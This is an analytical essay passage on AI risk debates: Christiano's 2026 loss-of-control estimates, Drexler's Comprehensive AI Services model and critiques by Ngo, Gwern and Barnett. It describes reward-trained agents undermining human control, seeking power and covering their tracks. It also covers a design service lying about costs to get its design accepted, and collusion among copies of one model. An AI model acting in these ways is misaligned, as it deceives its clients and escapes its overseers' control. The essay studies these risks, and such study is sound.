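Elverlin made his remark about "safety-washing" in response to a request for research proposals on testing what AI systems can do. He used the word for the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. He considered the frameworks "roadmaps towards an unsurvivable future". He also thought nobody could draw conclusions relevant to decisions from tests like Cybench and RE-Bench, which measure skill at hacking and machine learning engineering.

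Someone who worked on the request replied that the companies weren't the main audience for the test results, and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't govern deployment decisions in the long term. They added that the tests, though imperfect, gave some evidence about abilities that matter for cyberattacks and automated AI research. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but it doesn't rebut Elverlin's charge against the frameworks. Elverlin's comment gives no evidence for that charge.

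In Christiano's story, the safety measures are sincere and work for years. If the companies' frameworks are mostly for show, the real world is less like this story and closer to the messier future that Christiano thought was likely but didn't write about.

Elverlin made his comment on delay in a thread about PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Another commenter had written that a five-year delay wouldn't be worth it if it cut existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent) by only 0.001 percentage points, but that they would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the cut were something like 10 points. Elverlin answered that he did believe in a reduction of about 10 points, and that the thread probably wasn't the best place to argue about it.

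So the figure was originally someone else's hypothetical, and Elverlin adopted it without explaining how the extra years would help. Christiano's story offers some support, because a slower transition gives people more time, but delaying the boom is different from slowing it. Christiano wrote that he hadn't chosen a story in which alignment work done in advance is particularly valuable, since much of the important work would happen during the boom with AI assistance. On this view, five extra years would help more once the dangerous systems exist and researchers can study them.

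### Christiano in September 2026

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that he was joining that board too. He remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

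In his own post on the appointment, Christiano wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put it at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. By these estimates, the annual risk grows: if the first year goes well, the risk over the following two is about 11.5%, or roughly 6% a year.

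He gave two reasons. The first is that AI may soon automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted that full automation could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. The automated researchers would then build better ones. He wrote that algorithms could improve more in the six months after full automation than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed that this would produce superintelligence.

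The second reason is that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. This could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks.

The second reason is essentially the mechanism of the 2021 story, and Christiano's view of it has changed little. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that there is probably no physical reward function that we'd want an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. The evidence, however, has changed. In the 2023 talk he called such failures plausible and said that, if they were real, clear experimental evidence would probably come in advance. By 2026 he thought public evidence from recent incidents suggested the danger was more than theoretical.

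His view of how much time people will have has changed more. In 2021 he told commenters that he expected people to have much longer to work on the problem than they do in the story, perhaps long enough for AI systems to solve alignment. In the reply to Yudkowsky he argued that AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. He already saw a real chance then that the world would be transformed within months, but in 2026 a fast transition was central to his concern, and he warned that an intelligence explosion would make alignment harder.

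His 2023 estimate of 22% wasn't limited to three years, so 15% within three years could mean that he expects much of the same risk to arrive sooner. The new estimates therefore don't show that he now thinks a takeover is less likely.

Christiano has also moved somewhat closer to Elverlin on policy. In 2021 he said an international agreement to stop and study the technology might be the easiest way to avoid the failure in his story, though it wasn't what he mainly worked on. In 2026 he wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He didn't think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track. But he joined the board because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, whereas Elverlin had dismissed the companies' safety frameworks altogether.

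Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model. One commenter objected that most of the risk comes from training models and running them inside the company. This is a serious gap if Christiano's first reason is correct, because OpenAI could automate its own research with a model it never releases.

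## Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and the question session

Christiano's first reason for alarm in 2026 was that AI may soon automate AI research. Drexler had expected the same thing in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in an office next door to Bostrom's. He argued that AI could improve at an accelerating pace without any one system improving itself, so people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building the single dangerous agent that Bostrom described.

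### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler treated AI research as a collection of tasks, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and searching for better network architectures. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can gradually take over the parts of AI research that people still do. Each advance speeds up the next, and Drexler saw no obvious limit to the pace.

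None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything or rewrite its own code. A program that finds better architectures can pass them to another program that trains a translation system, and neither program has to change while it runs. The technology as a whole improves because human developers, and later automated ones, keep replacing its programs with better versions.

Separating learning from work may sound odd because people do both with the same brain. Drexler gave the example of a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves hard problems, and whom we would call intelligent. AI systems often work this way already, since a released version can be fixed software while the learning happens elsewhere, often from the pooled experience of many copies.

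For Drexler, general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities. He wrote in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", because a *comprehensive* set of services includes the service of creating new ones. If a client asks for something that no existing service can do, the system builds one that can.

Drexler's model still allows for agents, such as self-driving cars. He saw them as products that developers can choose to build, and he didn't think progress depended on them. Developers could also use the services to build an agent with open-ended goals, but he thought they would have little reason to, because the services would already provide anything useful such an agent could. Critics have mostly attacked this claim about developers' incentives.

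### Designing a bridge with bounded services

Drexler used engineering design to show how services might handle work that seems to need a planning agent. Suppose city officials want a bridge. One service talks to them and turns their wishes and sketches into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into a specification with loads, costs and deadlines. A third proposes designs, simulates them, scores them and stores the useful parts in a library. Other services look for flaws or predict what residents would object to, such as a span too low for ships. The officials then choose a design, and developers later use experience with the finished bridge to improve the services.

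Each service gets an input, works on it for a limited time with limited resources, and returns a result. Drexler wrote that optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He argued that stronger optimization makes a service more focused on its task, because effort spent on anything else is wasted.

A design service might still mislead the officials to get its design built. Suppose the design is worth 100 points to the city, and there is a 50% chance that the officials will accept it. If developers reward the service for the expected result, it scores 50, but it can score 90 by giving a dishonest cost estimate that raises the chance of acceptance to 90%. Drexler proposed scoring advice on the assumption that the client follows it. The score is then 100 whatever the chance of acceptance, so the service gains nothing by persuading the officials. He admitted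 that competition could undo this, because the developers whose systems give the most appealing advice may win the most customers.

Drexler also denied that a set of services must add up to one agent. Even if every service maximizes a utility function, the group needn't maximize any. Suppose three services rank bridge designs as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and decide by majority vote. The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no utility function can produce that cycle. But this only shows that a group of services doesn't have to behave like an agent. A company that uses thousands of services to raise its profits might well behave like one, and Drexler expected organizations that use AI services to seek power and resources.

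Richard Ngo described the central difficulty in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019): the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but the weaker each one is, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times and was sceptical of many of its conclusions.

In the bridge example, the difficulty is coordination. If the steel arrives late or the ground is soft, someone has to revise the specification, reorder the work and decide which services to call on next. An "overseer" service that did this would need broad knowledge of the world, plans that run for years, and control over the other services. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, their disagreement was about how well the divided version would compete.

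### What an attendee remembered

Elverlin compiled most of the questions for Drexler in a set of slides before the session, and the group didn't get to the last few. Drexler asked him not to upload a recording, and his reason is not known. One reader wondered whether Drexler was worried about seeming to endorse answers he had given on the spot, and suggested letting him edit a transcript, but no transcript has appeared. Another reader, who had missed the session, noted on AI Safety Reading Group that the slides didn't seem to contain Drexler's answers, and asked for notes.

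An attendee then wrote down two of Drexler's answers from memory. This account is the only known source for what he said, and the attendee was critical of both answers.

The first question was about an essay by the writer Gwern, who argues that AI systems built as tools tend to become agents. According to the attendee, Elverlin equated the contrast between tools and agents with that between distributed and centralized processing. Drexler said these were different contrasts, but went on to discuss centralization, which he thought had no particular significance. He said that even within one neural network, different processes switch on for different tasks, and you can regard them as different services. He considered the overlap between processes in the human brain a design flaw. The attendee thought the two men had misunderstood each other and that nobody had addressed the question about tools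 and agents.

Drexler was right to reject Elverlin's comparison, because a large translation network is centralized but still a tool, while a swarm of drones hunting a target is distributed but acts as an agent. However, Drexler's own answer, if the attendee remembered it correctly, makes the idea of a service too broad to be reassuring. Ngo had already pointed out that unless each service performs a specific known task, you could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

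### Gwern's case for agents

A tool, in the sense Gwern discusses, works out the best action and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. An agent also takes the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

Gwern first argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are worth more money because people are slow. Suppose each round of work on the bridge takes ten days, nine for design and one for human review. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, a round takes 1.09 days, and the review accounts for 92% of it. Making the design service even faster would hardly help, but removing the reviewer would make each round about 12 times faster, and that speedup grows as the design service gets faster.

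Drexler partly answered this in his report. He accepted that speed would push people out of missile defence and financial trading, but thought leaders would keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed. He argued that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that even a hurried leader can choose among them.

Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, is evidence against this. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, players added a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. But chess players all want to win, whereas a city has to decide what it wants from a bridge, so human choice should keep some of its value even when AI predicts the consequences better.

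Ngo argued that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, a company has no reason to keep the executive, and its owners may give the combined system an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can decide to only answer questions. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

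Drexler can accept most of this. An automated research service could choose its own data and experiments, but the product it builds, such as the bridge designer, would not need that freedom. His model also allows agents that carry out bounded tasks. To refute it, Gwern would have to show that agents with open-ended goals do better than agents with limited ones, and he doesn't quite do so in the essay.

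But the commercial pressure to build agents seems real. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that AI companies are trying to build them because users want them and it makes business sense. If customers keep asking for longer and less supervised tasks, the limits on each task will gradually loosen, even if nobody sets out to build an agent with open-ended goals.

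### Counting leaves and driving on Mars

The second question was about Drexler's optimism that AI could keep advancing without theoretical breakthroughs. According to the attendee, Drexler repeated that AI would probably get better at particular tasks. A system good at counting the leaves on a tree would not be good at navigating a Mars rover, even if the same advanced learning algorithm had produced systems for both tasks. The attendee couldn't identify any crisp argument for this.

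Drexler argued in his report that even a system with a perfect learning algorithm would need time and data to learn each skill. He therefore expected broad ability to come from many specialists, as it does in a company, where chemists and accountants can train separately because their knowledge hardly overlaps. He found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge.

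A general model has since helped to navigate a Mars rover. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another world. The engineers used Claude, a language model that people also use for writing and programming. NASA says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a path of about 400 metres through a field of rocks.

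This undermines the lesson Drexler seems to have drawn from his example, that developers would need a separate system for each skill. It doesn't refute the example itself as the attendee recorded it, because Claude learned from an enormous range of material, and a system trained only to count leaves still couldn't plan a drive.

The drive is also a good example of a service. Claude received the same images and data that human planners use and returned waypoints, which NASA describes as fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. The job was limited and had a clear end, and Claude didn't need a goal of its own about Mars to do it.

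### One general model in many jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of the report, Drexler conceded that he had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas a single technology now translated, wrote code and answered medical questions. But he argued that "General capabilities can support focused roles", since developers can adapt a general model to a task with extra training or just a prompt.

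He made a more damaging concession about agents, accepting that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He still saw no good reason to build powerful unified agents, but thought people probably would.

Matthew Barnett, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, explained how general models change the economics of automation. If automating each task separately cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and take a long time to reach the rest. But if a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion and every later one a thousandth of that. The figures are invented, but they show why automation could spread much more suddenly than Drexler's picture suggests.

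Barnett still expected some specialization, because smaller models are cheaper to run. He thought a translation service, for example, would need much less computation than an AI chief executive. He also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge, unified system. A commenter objected that copies of GPT-4 have the same memories and mostly the same values, so they are closer to one big agent than to the modular economy Drexler had described. Barnett answered that GPT-4 didn't plot or coordinate with its copies, and was just a bounded service.

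Barnett was right about GPT-4, but giving a general model a bounded job doesn't remove its other abilities. A specialized leaf counter can't break into a bank because it lacks the skills. A general model assigned to count leaves may have them, and only its training, its instructions and the limits on its access stop it. This makes inner alignment important again, a problem Drexler's specialists would largely have avoided.

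Barnett warned that a flaw in one base model could carry over to services built on it throughout the economy. Drexler's plan for preventing collusion relies on critics with different knowledge and abilities competing to find faults in each other's proposals. If the bridge designer and its critics all come from the same model, they may miss the same faults. Drexler answered in his review that training and prompts can make copies of a model more diverse, and that developers don't have to let them communicate or remember earlier sessions. These measures should make deliberate collusion harder, but they don't remove a blind spot that all the copies share.

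By 2025, developers were combining general models with specialized tools. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model coordinates 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He saw such systems as the architecture he had anticipated, with generality now a specialized role. He admitted, though, that he had had no idea how strong and general language models would become. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 441* (2026), credits him with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent.

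Drexler argued that specialists are more economical because the cost of training rises with the square of a model's size, since a bigger model also needs more data. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, which together have ten times as many parameters. But by the same rule, the 100 models need ten times as much training data in total, and their combined capacity is useful only if they learn different things. Drexler acknowledged that the difficulty of finding the right data and expertise had held specialization back, but he expected AI assistance to remove this obstacle.

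These systems also have a component much like Ngo's overseer. Drexler wrote in 2025 that a model specialized in coordination could direct enormous AI resources even if it had few abilities of its own. He suggested filtering the coordinator's training data to limit what it knows, and controlling which outside resources it can use. The second measure seems more practical, because he also expects coordinators to specialize in broad understanding and high-level reasoning, and filtering out too much knowledge would make them worse at this. These measures still leave the question on which he and Ngo disagreed in 2019, whether a coordinator with such limits can compete with one that has none.
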